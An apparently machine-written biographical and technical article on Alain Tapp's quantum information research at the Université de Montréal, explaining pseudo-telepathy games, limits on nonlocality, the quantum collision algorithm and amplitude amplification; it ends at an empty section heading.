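# Alain Tapp: from quantum information theory to machine learning at Mila

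## Who is Alain Tapp, and how did Tapp come to quantum information?

Alain Tapp is a professor in the computer science department of the Université de Montréal, the Département d'informatique et de recherche opérationnelle (DIRO). From graduate school in the 1990s until the mid-2010s, he worked mainly on cryptography and quantum information, the study of what computers and communication can do when single particles carry the data. He then moved to machine learning, and since 2016 he has been an associate member of Mila, the Quebec Artificial Intelligence Institute. In the *BibTeX records* of dblp, a computer science bibliography, his entries up to 2016 are nearly all on quantum or cryptographic topics, while nearly all the new work from 2019 onward concerns language, fairness, neural networks or robots.

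### Education and posts

Tapp earned all three degrees at the Université de Montréal. Tapp's web page lists a B.Sc. with a double major in mathematics and computer science (1993) and an M.Sc. in computer science, specializing in cryptology, under Claude Crépeau and Gilles Brassard (1995). Tapp completed a Ph.D. in quantum information processing in 1999, supervised by Brassard and Pierre McKenzie, a complexity theorist in the same department.

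Tapp's master's thesis seems to have been about cryptography rather than quantum information. Crépeau's list of supervised theses at McGill University gives its title as *Évaluation de fonctions sur données privées*, the evaluation of functions on private data. Cryptographers call this problem secure multiparty computation, in which several people compute a result from their combined data, such as the outcome of a vote, without revealing their inputs to one another. Tapp published on the problem for years afterwards. He therefore seems to have come to quantum information through cryptography, though he had quantum researchers around him from the start. He dates his membership of the Laboratoire d'informatique théorique et quantique (LITQ), the university's laboratory for theoretical and quantum computing, to 1993, when he began graduate study.

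Tapp's page omits the period between his doctorate and his first faculty post, but the affiliations on his papers fill the gap. In January 1999 he still had a Montréal address on *The cost of exactly simulating quantum entanglement with classical communication* (1999), by Brassard, Cleve and Tapp. By March 2000 he had moved to the University of Waterloo in Ontario. *Private Quantum Channels and the Cost of Randomizing Quantum Information*, by Mosca, Tapp and de Wolf, lists him there on a postdoctoral fellowship from NSERC, the Canadian government's research council for science and engineering. According to a footnote in *Quantum Amplitude Amplification and Estimation*, by Brassard, Høyer and colleagues (2000), he was at Waterloo's centre for cryptographic research in May 2000 and had done most of his work on that paper earlier, in Montréal.

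His host at Waterloo was Michele Mosca, a co-author of both 2000 papers. The earliest entry in Mosca's list of former postdoctoral fellows, the Institute for Quantum Computing's *Past Postdoctoral Fellows and Students*, is "Alan Tapp, 1999 – 2001". The first name is misspelt, but the place and dates match, so this is almost certainly Alain Tapp.

Tapp joined DIRO in 2001 and became a full professor in 2012. He was a regular member of the Institut transdisciplinaire d'information quantique (INTRIQ), a quantum information research institute, from 2006 to 2013, and directed it from July 2010 to June 2012. He has belonged to the Centre de recherches mathématiques, a mathematics institute in Montreal, since 2009. Apart from the two years at Waterloo, he has spent his whole academic life at one university.

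### Why Montreal

In 1993, that university was a very good place to study quantum information, mainly because of Brassard. He had started a computer science degree there at 13 and was a full professor at 33, according to BetaKit's *Montréal computer scientist Gilles Brassard wins Turing Award for quantum discoveries*. In 1984, he and Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, published the first practical protocol for quantum cryptography, building on earlier ideas of Stephen Wiesner. One party sends the other a stream of particles whose states encode random bits. An eavesdropper who measures the particles disturbs some of them, which the two parties can detect by comparing a sample of their results. If the sample has few enough errors, they distil a secret key from the rest. Because the protocol's security depends on physics, a faster computer does not help the eavesdropper.

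In 1993, the year Tapp began graduate work, Brassard, Bennett, Crépeau and three others described quantum teleportation, a way to transfer the state of one particle to another at a distance. Two of the six were Tapp's master's supervisors. *CIFAR’s Gilles Brassard and Charles H. Bennett receive 2025 ACM A.M. Turing Award* (Khan, 2026) credits the teleportation work with establishing entanglement as a practical resource. The Turing Award is computing's highest honour and carries $1 million. *Quantum physicists Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard win $1m Turing Award* (Banks, 2026) reproduces the citation, which recognises the pair's role in "establishing the foundations of quantum information science".

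*Gilles Brassard*, a profile by the research council NSERC, goes further and calls Brassard the founder of the field in Canada. NSERC helped fund Brassard's research, and he has been a member of CIFAR, the research organization that published Khan's article, since 2002, so both are likely to speak well of him. Thesis records are more neutral evidence, and they show a school forming, with five quantum theses at Montréal between 1995 and 1999 besides Tapp's own. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Andre Berthiaume* records a 1995 doctorate on the quantum computer, under Brassard. Crépeau and Brassard together supervised the other four, which were a master's thesis on simulating quantum cryptographic protocols (1995), doctorates by Louis Salvail (1997) and Jeroen van de Graaf (1998) on quantum cryptography, and a master's thesis on purifying entanglement (1999).

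Peter Høyer came from the University of Aarhus in Denmark to do part of the amplitude amplification research in Brassard's department. During Tapp's doctorate, Tapp, Brassard and Høyer also devised a quantum algorithm for the collision problem, which is to find two inputs that a function sends to the same output.

### Tapp's quantum students

After joining the faculty, Tapp supervised students jointly with Brassard. Anne Broadbent's *Academic Path* page at the University of Ottawa lists her as a graduate student at LITQ from 2002 to 2008 under both of them. Her master's thesis (2004) was on pseudo-telepathy games, and her doctoral thesis (2008) was on nonlocality, cryptography and complexity. These topics nearly cover Tapp's own interests at the time. Like Tapp, Broadbent went on to a postdoctoral fellowship at Waterloo. She is now a full professor of mathematics at Ottawa and a member of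 INTRIQ, the institute Tapp once directed. In 2016 she won the Aisenstadt Prize from the Centre de recherches mathématiques.

Dave Touchette later did a doctorate under Brassard and Tapp on whether quantum processing helps when people communicate over a noisy channel or compress data, according to *A taste for quantum computing*, a Université de Sherbrooke profile of him. Their work together included *Noisy Interactive Quantum Communication*, about conversations in which both sides send quantum messages back and forth over an unreliable line. Brassard, Tapp and Touchette wrote the first version in 2013, and Ashwin Nayak and Falk Unger had joined them by the 2014 conference version. Touchette then did postdoctoral work at Waterloo with Nayak and Debbie Leung, and also worked there with Norbert Lütkenhaus on quantum key distribution. In August 2019 he became the first professor in Sherbrooke's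 computer science department to join its Institut quantique.

Tapp may well have supervised others. Samuel Ranellucci and Hugue Blier each wrote several papers with him, but a shared paper does not prove supervision. For example, Stacey Jeffery published on secure voting with Broadbent and Tapp in 2010, but Mosca lists her as a student at Waterloo from 2009 to 2014.

### Qubits, measurement and entanglement

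An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit, the quantum unit of information, can be in a weighted combination of the two, written α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. The amplitudes α and β are complex numbers with |α|² + |β|² = 1. Measuring the qubit gives an ordinary bit, which is 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|². The qubit is then in the state matching the result and its original amplitudes are lost, which is why an eavesdropper in quantum cryptography leaves traces.

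A qubit differs from a bit whose value is merely unknown, and the difference shows when the measurement changes. Suppose the measuring device has a dial set to an angle x. At that setting, outcome 0 stands for the state cos(x/2)|0⟩ + sin(x/2)|1⟩, and outcome 1 stands for the state perpendicular to it. The ordinary test of 0 against 1 is the setting 0°. A qubit with equal weights, (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2, gives 0 or 1 with equal probability at 0°, but always gives 0 at 90°. A bit that was secretly 0 or 1 would still give either outcome with equal probability at 90°.

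Entanglement needs at least two qubits. The standard example is the pair in the state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, one of the so-called Bell states. Two people, by custom Alice and Bob, take one qubit each and move far apart. Neither qubit has a definite state of its own; only the pair does. Suppose Alice measures at angle x and gets 0. Bob's qubit is then in the state cos(x/2)|0⟩ + sin(x/2)|1⟩, and if he measures at angle y, he gets 0 with probability cos²((x − y)/2). If Alice gets 1, Bob gets 1 with that same probability. So the chance that the two results agree is

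cos²((x − y)/2),

which depends only on the difference between the two angles. Each result taken alone is a fair coin toss, whatever the other person does. Bob therefore cannot learn from his results which angle Alice chose, or whether she measured at all, and the pair cannot carry a message.

The pair becomes useful, though, when Alice can also send Bob an ordinary message. In teleportation, Alice has another qubit, whose unknown state she wants to transfer to Bob. She measures it jointly with her half of the pair and gets one of four outcomes, which she sends to Bob in two ordinary bits. Bob uses them to choose which of four fixed operations to apply to his half, which then takes on the state of Alice's original qubit. The two bits are random and contain no information about that state, so an eavesdropper learns nothing about it.

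Suppose Alice and Bob each choose to measure at 0° or 90°. Their results always agree when the angles are equal and are independent when the angles differ. Two people with no quantum equipment could produce this pattern by writing down the same two random bits before parting, then each reading out the first bit at 0° and the second at 90°. Physicists call such instructions local hidden variables.

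With other angles the trick fails. Brassard and colleagues use the following settings in their 1999 paper:

| Alice's angle | Bob's angle | Chance that the results agree |
|---|---|---|
| −22.5° | 22.5° | about 85% |
| −22.5° | −67.5° | about 85% |
| 67.5° | 22.5° | about 85% |
| 67.5° | −67.5° | about 15% |

Suppose Alice and Bob try to imitate this with prepared answers, one for each angle. They want to agree in the first three cases and disagree in the last. But if Alice's answer at −22.5° equals both of Bob's answers, and her answer at 67.5° equals Bob's at 22.5°, then all four answers are the same and the last case fails. Any prepared list therefore meets at most three of the four conditions, and choosing among lists at random cannot raise the average above 75 percent. The entangled pair meets each condition about 85 percent of the time. This is a form of the theorem that the physicist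 John Bell proved in 1964. The pair displays nonlocality, which means that distant measurements are correlated in a way that instructions shared beforehand cannot explain, although the correlations carry no message.

Brassard, Cleve and Tapp chose to measure how far the prepared answers fall short by letting Alice and Bob talk after they learn their angles and counting the bits they need. For the four cases above, one bit is enough. Before parting, Alice and Bob randomly draw an answer for each of Alice's two angles and an answer for Bob in each of the four combinations of angles, with the right odds given what Alice will say. Alice then uses the one bit to tell Bob which angle she has, and he looks up his answer. This works without a reply from Bob because the odds of Alice's result do not depend on his angle.

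Counting bits in this way belongs to communication complexity, which studies the minimum number of bits that separated parties must exchange to compute a function of their combined inputs. This approach turned a puzzle from the foundations of physics into a problem that a computer scientist trained in cryptography could work on. It also led Tapp and his colleagues to pseudo-telepathy games, which players can win every time without communicating only if they share entanglement.

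## What is quantum pseudo-telepathy, and what did Tapp and colleagues prove about it?

The easiest pseudo-telepathy game to explain is the magic square game. A referee sends Alice a random row number and Bob a random column number, each from 1 to 3. Alice replies with three bits to fill her row of a 3 by 3 grid, and Bob with three bits to fill his column. Alice's bits must add up to an even number and Bob's to an odd number. They win if they put the same bit in the cell where her row and his column cross. They can agree on any plan beforehand, but they cannot communicate once they have their numbers.

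Without entanglement, a plan fixes Alice's answers for the three rows and Bob's for the three columns. If their answers agreed in all nine cells, they would form a single grid with even rows and odd columns. Such a grid is impossible because its nine bits would have an even total when added by row and an odd total when added by column. The players therefore disagree in at least one cell and lose at least one of the nine question pairs. A plan in which Alice's rows are 000, 000 and 110 and each of Bob's columns is 001 loses only one, because the answers differ only in the bottom right corner. Choosing among plans at random cannot raise the average, so the best classical winning rate is 8/9, or about 88.9 percent.

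Entangled players can win every time. Alice and Bob share two Bell pairs, so each holds two qubits, and they measure them according to a table. This is the version in *Quantum-Classical Separation in Bounded-Resource Tasks Arising from Measurement Contextuality* (2025), by Google Quantum AI and collaborators:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | Z on second qubit | Z on first qubit | ZZ |
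| Row 2 | X on first qubit | X on second qubit | XX |
| Row 3 | −XZ | −ZX | YY |

Z is the measurement at 0° and X is the measurement at 90°. Y is a third kind of measurement, which involves complex amplitudes and has no setting on the dial. A pair of letters stands for the parity of the results on the first and second qubits, which is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. A minus sign means that the player flips the bit.

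For row 1, Alice measures both qubits at 0° and writes down the second result, the first result and their parity, which always add up to an even number. Row 2 works the same way at 90°. In columns 1 and 2, the flip makes Bob's total odd. Row 3 and column 3 need joint measurements, which give the parities without revealing the separate results.

Ordinary bits cannot consistently fill the bottom right cell. If each qubit carried fixed answers for X and Z, row 3 would require this cell to equal the sum of all four answers (modulo 2), and column 3 would require the opposite bit. In quantum mechanics, X and Z are matrices, and XZ = −ZX. The row and the column multiply them in different orders, and the resulting minus sign flips the bit. There is no contradiction, because nobody measures row 3 and column 3 on the same qubits.

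Alice and Bob also agree in the shared cell. The two halves of a Bell pair always give equal results when measured at equal angles, so the parities match. Y results always differ on this Bell pair, but the corner cell combines two of them, so the differences cancel.

### The 1999 paper and the distributed Deutsch-Jozsa game

Tapp's first game of this kind comes from the 1999 paper on imitating entanglement with classical messages. Brassard and colleagues proved that, for a single Bell pair, four bits of communication are enough to reproduce the results of any measurement set by a single angle, and eight bits are enough for all the standard measurements of a qubit. This is surprising because Alice would need infinitely many bits to tell Bob an arbitrary angle exactly. Steiner independently found that a finite amount of communication is enough, according to *Classical simulation of quantum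 entanglement without local hidden variables*. But when measurements act on several pairs together, the number of bits needed grows exponentially with the number of pairs.

The proof uses a game that later authors named after an algorithm by David Deutsch and Richard Jozsa. Alice gets a string x and Bob a string y, each of N = 2^k bits. The referee promises that the strings are either equal or differ in exactly half their positions. The players' answers must be equal if and only if the strings are equal, and each answer must be only k bits long, so the players cannot simply repeat their strings.

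Entangled players share k Bell pairs, whose joint state is

(1/√N) Σ_j |j⟩|j⟩,

where j runs over the N possible strings of k bits. They then proceed as follows:

1. Each player flips the sign of |j⟩ wherever his or her own string has a 1 in place j. The state becomes (1/√N) Σ_j (−1)^(x_j + y_j) |j⟩|j⟩.
2. Each applies a Hadamard transform, which turns |j⟩ into (1/√N) Σ_a (−1)^(j·a) |a⟩. Here j·a is the number of places where j and a both have a 1.
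3. Each measures the k qubits and gives the result as the answer.

Before the measurement, the amplitude for Alice to answer a and Bob to answer b is

(1/N^(3/2)) Σ_j (−1)^(x_j + y_j + j·a + j·b).

When a = b, the last two terms in the exponent add up to an even number and drop out, so all N matching pairs of answers have the same amplitude. Squaring it and multiplying by N gives the probability that the answers agree:

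Pr[a = b] = ((1/N) Σ_j (−1)^(x_j + y_j))².

If the strings are equal, every term is +1 and the probability of equal answers is 1. If they differ in exactly half their places, the terms cancel and the probability is 0. The promise is essential because strings that differ in a quarter of their places would produce equal answers a quarter of the time.

To imitate these measurements without entanglement, the players must exchange at least a constant times 2^k bits. The proof uses an earlier result by Harry Buhrman, Cleve and Avi Wigderson that deciding with certainty whether two such strings are equal takes at least c·2^k bits of communication, for some constant c. Suppose Alice and Bob could imitate the entangled players with f bits. Alice could then send her k-bit answer to Bob, who would compare it with his own to learn whether the strings were equal. This would take f + k bits in total, so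 f + k must be at least c·2^k. The bound is close to the most they could need, since Alice can always send Bob her whole string, which takes 2^k bits.

The bound does not settle the game for small k, because the constant may be small. Classical players can always win for k = 1, 2 and 3. Viktor Galliard, Stefan Wolf and Tapp proved that classical players cannot always win for k = 4, where the strings have 16 bits. Their proof combines graph theory with a computer search through cases.

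Others have since reduced the communication needed to imitate a single entangled pair from eight bits to one, as Broadbent and Tapp reported in *Can quantum mechanics help distributed computing?* (2008). In *The minimal communication cost for simulating entangled qubits* (2022), Renner and Quintino gave a method for partly entangled pairs that needs a single trit (a digit with three possible values), or a single bit if the entanglement is weak enough.

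### The 2005 survey

In their 2005 survey, *Quantum Pseudo-Telepathy*, Brassard, Broadbent and Tapp gathered all the pseudo-telepathy games they knew of under one definition. The 1999 paper had not used the term. Some games that seem to require telepathy do not qualify. In one, Alice and Bob each hear the name of an animal and must say whether they heard the same one. They cannot win this game using entanglement, because a winning strategy would let them signal faster than light.

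A common definition let the authors compare games that physicists had described in quite different terms. They found that a game published by Adán Cabello was equivalent to the magic square game, although the two look nothing alike. This may explain why sources disagree about who invented the magic square game. The survey credits Padmanabhan Aravind, building on David Mermin, while *The Mermin-Peres Magic Square Game With Three or More Players* (2026) credits Cabello with inventing it and Aravind and Brassard's group with popularising it.

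In the survey, Tapp and his colleagues also looked for the smallest games. No two-player game works if each player answers with a single bit. With three players, one bit and one qubit each are enough, in a game based on work by Daniel Greenberger, Michael Horne and Anton Zeilinger (GHZ). Each player gets a bit, with an even number of 1s among the three. Their answers must add up to an even number if all three got 0, and to an odd number otherwise. Classical players can win in at most three of the four possible cases. The survey left open whether any two-player game uses fewer questions than the magic square. Nicolas Gisin, André Méthot and Valerio Scarani then proved in *Pseudo-telepathy* that none does.

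The effect was much older than its name. In the 1960s, Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker found finite sets of directions in space that nobody can label 0 or 1 so that every three perpendicular directions include exactly one 1 and no two perpendicular directions are both 1. In 1983, Peter Heywood and Michael Redhead combined this result with entanglement. In the game version of their argument, Alice labels a set of perpendicular directions, Bob labels one direction from that set, and their labels for that direction must match. Brassard and colleagues call this probably the first pseudo-telepathy game, and say that physicists long overlooked Heywood and Redhead's paper and often credited GHZ or Mermin instead.

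In 1993, Andrew Yao asked whether quantum mechanics can reduce the communication needed for a task shared between distant parties. According to the survey's main text, Heywood and Redhead had already solved a version of this problem ten years earlier. According to a footnote, one could argue instead that the first solution dates from 1997, because pseudo-telepathy games do not solve Yao's problem as stated. That year, Cleve and Buhrman showed in *Substituting Quantum Entanglement for Communication* that entanglement lets one of three parties learn the value of a function after two bits of communication instead of three.

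The footnote's argument is stronger. In communication complexity, one party must learn the value of a function that depends on the other's input. This always takes some communication, because otherwise the parties could signal faster than light. A game that players win without communicating must therefore be a different kind of task.

### Noise and laboratory demonstrations

Real equipment makes errors, so players in a laboratory cannot win every round. A single win does not prove anything either, because classical players may guess correctly. Brassard and colleagues point out that many physicists had nevertheless written of refuting classical physics in a single run. An experiment can, however, show quantum players winning significantly more often than any classical strategy would allow.

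How much error this allows depends on the game. The survey gives exact figures for a version of the GHZ game with many players, assuming that everything except the detectors is perfect. As the number of players grows, detectors that each give the right result more than about 85 percent of the time are good enough. If the detectors never err but sometimes fail to respond, they need to respond just over half the time. In the magic square game, the players must lose less than one round in nine to all sources of error combined.

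Experiments have now passed that threshold. In *Experimental Demonstration of Quantum Pseudotelepathy*, Xu, Zhen and colleagues (2022) played the game with pairs of photons. Each pair carried both Bell pairs, one in the photons' polarization and the other in their orbital angular momentum (the twist of the light wave), so the team did not have to detect four photons at once. They won 1,009,610 of 1,075,930 rounds, or 93.84 percent, and more than 91 percent for each of the nine question pairs.

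The highest winning rate so far seems to be the average of 98.30 percent that Google Quantum AI reported in *Quantum-Classical Separation in Bounded-Resource Tasks Arising from Measurement Contextuality*, published in *Science* in 2026. The team used a superconducting processor and ran 100,000 rounds for each question pair. It also played the many-player GHZ game with up to 71 qubits, one per player. The winning rate in that game always stayed above the classical limit, but the margin shrank as the number of players grew.

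Neither magic square experiment rules out every classical explanation. The photon experiment relies on the assumptions that Alice's and Bob's equipment did not communicate and that the detected photons were a fair sample of all those produced. Removing these assumptions would require placing the players too far apart for light to pass between them during a round and raising the overall detection efficiency above 87.5 percent. In Google's experiment, Alice's and Bob's qubits sit next to each other on one chip, so the results are better evidence about the quality of the processor than about nonlocality over a distance. The team presents such games as a way to benchmark quantum processors.

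### The inner product function

Pseudo-telepathy might suggest that entanglement can replace most communication. Tapp had already helped to prove that for some functions it replaces almost none. Alice has n bits x₁, …, x_n, Bob has n bits y₁, …, y_n, and Bob must find their inner product

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + x_n y_n (modulo 2).

Classically, a protocol that never errs needs n bits of communication, as many as Alice would use to send her whole input. In *Quantum Entanglement and the Communication Complexity of the Inner Product Function*, Cleve, van Dam and colleagues proved that it still needs n bits even if Alice and Bob share unlimited entanglement. If Alice and Bob send qubits instead, they need n/2, rounded up. Allowing errors reduces the communication only by a constant factor. For example, if Bob may be wrong 10 percent of the time, they still need at least about 0.41n bits, according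 to the paper's formula.

The proof turns any quantum protocol for the inner product into a way for Alice to send Bob her n-bit string x. Bob prepares an equal superposition of all 2^n possible inputs y, and the two run the protocol on it, then run it backwards to clear away everything except the answer. With one extra qubit prepared suitably, the answer appears as a sign, (−1)^(x·y), in front of each y. A Hadamard transform then turns these signs into x, so Bob learns all n of Alice's bits, whereas a run of a classical protocol would tell him only one. By a theorem of Alexander Holevo on how much information qubits can carry, Alice must send at least n/2 qubits for this, even with entanglement.

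Entanglement does help a little in at least one case. If each player has two bits and they must answer correctly at least 80 percent of the time, two bits of communication are enough with entanglement, but they need three without it.

### Why is quantum nonlocality not stronger?

The best-known nonlocal game is the CHSH game, named after the physicists John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt. Alice and Bob each get a random bit and answer with a bit. To win, they must give different answers if both received 1 and the same answer otherwise. The game is equivalent to the example of the four pairs of angles, so classical players can again win at most 75 percent of the time, and entangled players about 85.4 percent. CHSH is not a pseudo-telepathy game, because even entangled players sometimes lose.

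Boris Tsirelson proved in 1980 that no quantum strategy can win more than 85.4 percent of the time. The ban on faster-than-light messages does not explain this limit. Sandu Popescu and Daniel Rohrlich described an imaginary device, now called a nonlocal box, that would win every time and still carry no message. This leaves open why the limit is 85.4 percent.

Wim van Dam and Cleve independently found a partial reason. With perfect boxes, communication complexity would become trivial, meaning that Alice could compute any function of her input and Bob's, however long, after receiving a single bit from him. The inner product result shows that entanglement does not allow this. Tapp and five co-authors extended the argument to imperfect boxes in *A limit on nonlocality* (Brassard, Buhrman and colleagues, 2005; in print 2006). They proved that communication complexity would become trivial if players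 could win the CHSH game more than (3 + √6)/6 of the time, or about 90.8 percent. In this version, Alice's answer may sometimes be wrong, but the probability that it is right must stay above a fixed value greater than one half, however long the inputs are.

In the proof, Alice and Bob each end up with one bit, and the two bits should add up, modulo 2, to the value of the function. They start with a guess, for which they choose a random string z of the same length as Bob's input before they separate. Alice's bit is the value the function would have if Bob's input were z. Bob's bit is 0 if his input is z, and otherwise he tosses a coin for it. With n-bit inputs, the guess is right with probability 1/2 + 1/2^(n+1), barely better than chance.

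They then strengthen this tiny advantage by taking the majority of three independent guesses and repeating the process on the results. Two nonlocal boxes let them take a majority without communicating. If each majority step works more than 5/6 of the time, repetition raises the advantage to a fixed level, whatever the length of the inputs. When each box works with probability p, the step succeeds if both boxes work or both fail, which has probability p² + (1 − p)². This exceeds 5/6 when p is above about 90.8 percent. At the quantum value of 85.4 percent, the step succeeds only 3/4 of the time. The only communication is the bit Bob sends Alice at the end.

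If communication complexity cannot be trivial in the real world, this explains why nobody can win more than 90.8 percent of the time. Quantum mechanics implies this premise, as the inner product result shows, but using quantum mechanics to explain its own limit would be circular. Without quantum mechanics, the premise rests on the conviction of many computer scientists that a world with trivial communication complexity would be absurd. The argument also doesn't explain why the quantum limit is 85.4 percent rather than 90.8 percent.

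That gap was still open according to Botteron's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Nonlocal Games Through Communication Complexity and Quantum Cryptography*, which Broadbent co-supervised. There is good reason to think the 2006 method cannot close it. In *Tight Limits on Nonlocality from Nontrivial Communication Complexity*, Shutty, Wootters and Hayden (2018) treated the boxes as unreliable logic gates and proved that formulas built from such gates stop working at exactly the 90.8 percent threshold. Their result does not cover every way of using the boxes. They also built a different game, partly from the magic square, for which the same premise gives the exact quantum limit.

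Researchers have made more progress on boxes with particular kinds of noise. Nicolas Brunner and Paul Skrzypczyk considered a box that sometimes works perfectly and otherwise gives both players the same random bit. However rarely it works perfectly, players can combine many copies into a much better box, which makes communication complexity trivial. Such a box may win barely more than 75 percent of the time, so the winning rate alone does not determine whether a box makes communication complexity trivial. Botteron, Broadbent and Marc-Olivier Proulx found further examples in *Extending the Known Region of Nonlocal Boxes that Collapse Communication Complexity* (2023), and Botteron, Broadbent and three others found more in *Algebra of Nonlocal Boxes and the Collapse of Communication Complexity* (2023).

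The hard case is a box that, when it fails, gives the two players independent random bits. Salman Beigi and Amin Gohari proved that if such a box exceeds the quantum limit, combining copies of it cannot produce a better box of the same kind. Solving this case would settle the question for all boxes, because players can convert any other box into one of this kind with the same winning rate. If every such box above 85.4 percent made communication complexity trivial, the premise would completely explain Tsirelson's limit.

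## What did Tapp contribute to quantum algorithms and cryptography?

Tapp's best-known algorithms build on one that Lov Grover of Bell Labs published in 1996. Grover's algorithm finds an input for which a function outputs 1. It treats the function as a black box, so its efficiency is measured by the number of queries, or evaluations of the function. If only one of N inputs gives 1, a classical computer needs about N/2 queries on average, while Grover's algorithm needs a number proportional to √N.

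The algorithm starts with an equal superposition of all N inputs. Each round flips the sign of every solution's amplitude, then reflects all the amplitudes about their average. The flip puts the solutions' amplitudes below the average, so the reflection raises them above the rest. After enough rounds, a measurement will probably give a solution.

Tapp and three colleagues soon worked out the best number of rounds. *Tight bounds on quantum searching* (Boyer, Brassard and colleagues, 1996) showed that it is about (π/4)√(N/t) when t of the N inputs are solutions. Running more rounds than this lowers the chance of success. With 2^20 inputs (about a million) and one solution, 804 rounds find it almost certainly. If there are four solutions, the same 804 rounds find one with a probability of less than one in a million. For when t is unknown, the paper gives a version of the search that chooses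 the number of rounds at random from a range that grows after each failure. This takes less than four times as long as when t is known.

### The collision algorithm

In March 1997, Eric Rains asked in a talk at AT&T whether a quantum computer could find collisions (two inputs with the same output) faster than a classical one. By 1 May, Brassard, Høyer and Tapp had an algorithm that could, which they described in *Quantum Algorithm for the Collision Problem* (1997).

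Suppose that every output comes from exactly two of the N inputs. A classical computer can query random inputs and store the outputs until two match. About 1.18√N queries give an even chance of success, for the same reason that two people in quite a small group often share a birthday. Alternatively, a quantum computer can pick one input and use Grover's search to find its partner. This also takes on the order of √N queries, but almost no memory. The 1997 algorithm combines the two methods:

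1. Query k inputs and store each one with its output.
2. Sort the table by output, and stop if it already contains a collision.
3. Use Grover's search to find an input outside the table whose output is in the table.
4. Look up the stored input with that output.

Each stored input has one partner outside the table, so the search in step 3 has k solutions and takes about (π/4)√(N/k) rounds. A bigger table takes more queries to build but shortens the search. The two stages use a similar number of queries when k is about N^(1/3), and the total is then also of that order.

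For N = 1,000,000, the table holds 100 values and the search takes 78 rounds. Each round uses two queries, one to compute an output and one to erase it, so the algorithm needs about 260 queries and almost never fails. The classical method needs about 1,180 queries for an even chance of success. The advantage grows with N. For N = 10^18, the table holds a million values and the search takes about 785,000 rounds, while the classical method needs more than a billion queries.

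### Hash functions and the cost of memory

Collisions matter in cryptography because of hash functions, which condense a file of any length into a short fingerprint, often of 256 bits. A digital signature usually signs only the fingerprint, so a forger who finds two documents with the same fingerprint can get one signed and present the other. Finding a collision in a b-bit hash function takes about 2^(b/2) classical queries but only about 2^(b/3) with the quantum algorithm, which for 256 bits is a drop from 2^128 to about 2^85. Real hash functions are not exactly two-to-one, but the algorithm still works with a randomly chosen table and the version of quantum search that handles an unknown number of solutions.

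For several years, nobody could rule out a much faster quantum attack. Andris Ambainis pointed out in *Quantum lower bounds by quantum arguments* (2000) that if on the order of log N queries were enough, no hash function would resist quantum collision-finding. Scott Aaronson proved the first useful limit in *Quantum Lower Bound for the Collision Problem* (2001), showing that any quantum algorithm needs at least on the order of N^(1/5) queries. Weeks later, Shi's *Quantum lower bounds for the collision and the element distinctness problems* raised this to N^(1/3), so the 1997 query count is optimal up to a constant factor. Shi's proof required the function to have more possible outputs than inputs, a condition that Ambainis later removed. For finding many collisions at once, Bonnetain, Loyer and colleagues (2025) noted that the best algorithms still did not match the lower bound in every case.

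But query counts leave out the memory needed to store the table. The search looks up many entries in superposition, so the table has to be in quantum memory, which Brassard and colleagues called "a rather scarce resource". They hoped such memory would be easier to build if the computer only had to read it. In 2003, *How significant are the known collision and element distinctness quantum algorithms?* argued that the same amount of quantum hardware would give the same speedup if it ran ordinary Grover searches in parallel.

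The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein went further in *Cost analysis of hash collisions* (2009), arguing that the algorithm is worse value than classical hardware. Classical collision searches divide well among processors, so p processors are about p times as fast as one. For a 256-bit hash function, the quantum algorithm needs about 2^85 steps and 2^85 units of memory, while a classical machine with 2^85 processors would need only about 2^43 steps. Kudelski Security's *Defeating Quantum Algorithms with Hash Functions* (2017) concluded that a quantum computer would not help find hash collisions.

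In the same year, *An Efficient Quantum Collision Search Algorithm and Implications on Symmetric Cryptography* (Chailloux, Naya-Plasencia and Schrottenloher, 2017) presented an algorithm that avoids the large quantum memory. It stores only outputs that begin with a fixed run of zeros, and searches only among inputs whose outputs begin the same way. This keeps the table small enough to check one entry at a time, so it can be in ordinary memory. But the algorithm takes more steps, about 2^(2b/5) instead of 2^(b/3), and stores about 2^(b/5) values.

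For 256 bits, the low-memory algorithm needs about 2^102 steps and 2^51 stored values, while a single classical processor needs 2^128 steps. Whether this answers Bernstein depends on prices. If a stored value cost as much as a processor, the same money would buy 2^51 classical processors, which would need only about 2^77 steps. Ordinary memory is much cheaper, so the low-memory algorithm has a better case than the 1997 one, but quantum steps would also have to be cheap enough.

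### Amplitude amplification

Grover's search starts from a state in which every input is equally likely. In 1997, Brassard and Høyer realised that the same kind of round also works from other starting states. They developed this idea with Mosca and Tapp in the long paper of 2000, so Tapp helped turn it into a general method but did not originate it.

The method takes any quantum algorithm that makes no measurements and would give a good answer with probability a. It also needs a way to recognise good answers. Each round flips the sign of the good answers, runs the algorithm backwards, flips the sign of the all-zero starting state, and runs the algorithm forwards again.

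The effect is easiest to see as an arrow in a plane, with bad answers along the horizontal axis and good answers along the vertical one. The arrow starts at an angle θ above the horizontal, where sin²θ = a. Each round amounts to two reflections, which together turn the arrow by 2θ. After m rounds its angle is (2m + 1)θ, so the probability of a good answer is

sin²((2m + 1)θ).

If the algorithm starts with a 1 percent chance of success, θ is about 5.74° and the chance changes as follows:

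| Rounds | Angle | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.7° | 1.0% |
| 1 | 17.2° | 8.8% |
| 2 | 28.7° | 23.1% |
| 5 | 63.1° | 79.6% |
| 7 | 86.1° | 99.5% |
| 8 | 97.6° | 98.3% |
| 15 | 177.9° | 0.1% |

Seven rounds take 15 runs of the algorithm, counting the backward ones. Simply repeating the algorithm would take 100 runs on average to succeed once, and about 530 to match the success probability of seven rounds. Amplification needs fewer runs because it works with amplitudes, which are square roots of probabilities. The starting amplitude here is 0.1, and each of the first few rounds adds nearly 0.2. In general, amplification needs a number of runs proportional to 1/√a, compared with 1/a for repetition.

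Brassard and colleagues showed how to remove the remaining risk of failure when a is known exactly. One way is to lower the original algorithm's chance of success from, say, 1 percent to about 0.85 percent, which shrinks the angle so that eight rounds end at exactly 90°, where success is certain.

They also answered a practical objection to Grover's search, which is that people usually know something about the problem, so a good classical heuristic may beat a quantum computer that tries everything. Many heuristics make random guesses that are better than chance. Amplification can start from those guesses, and if the heuristic takes an expected time T, the quantum version takes time proportional to √T.

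### Counting solutions

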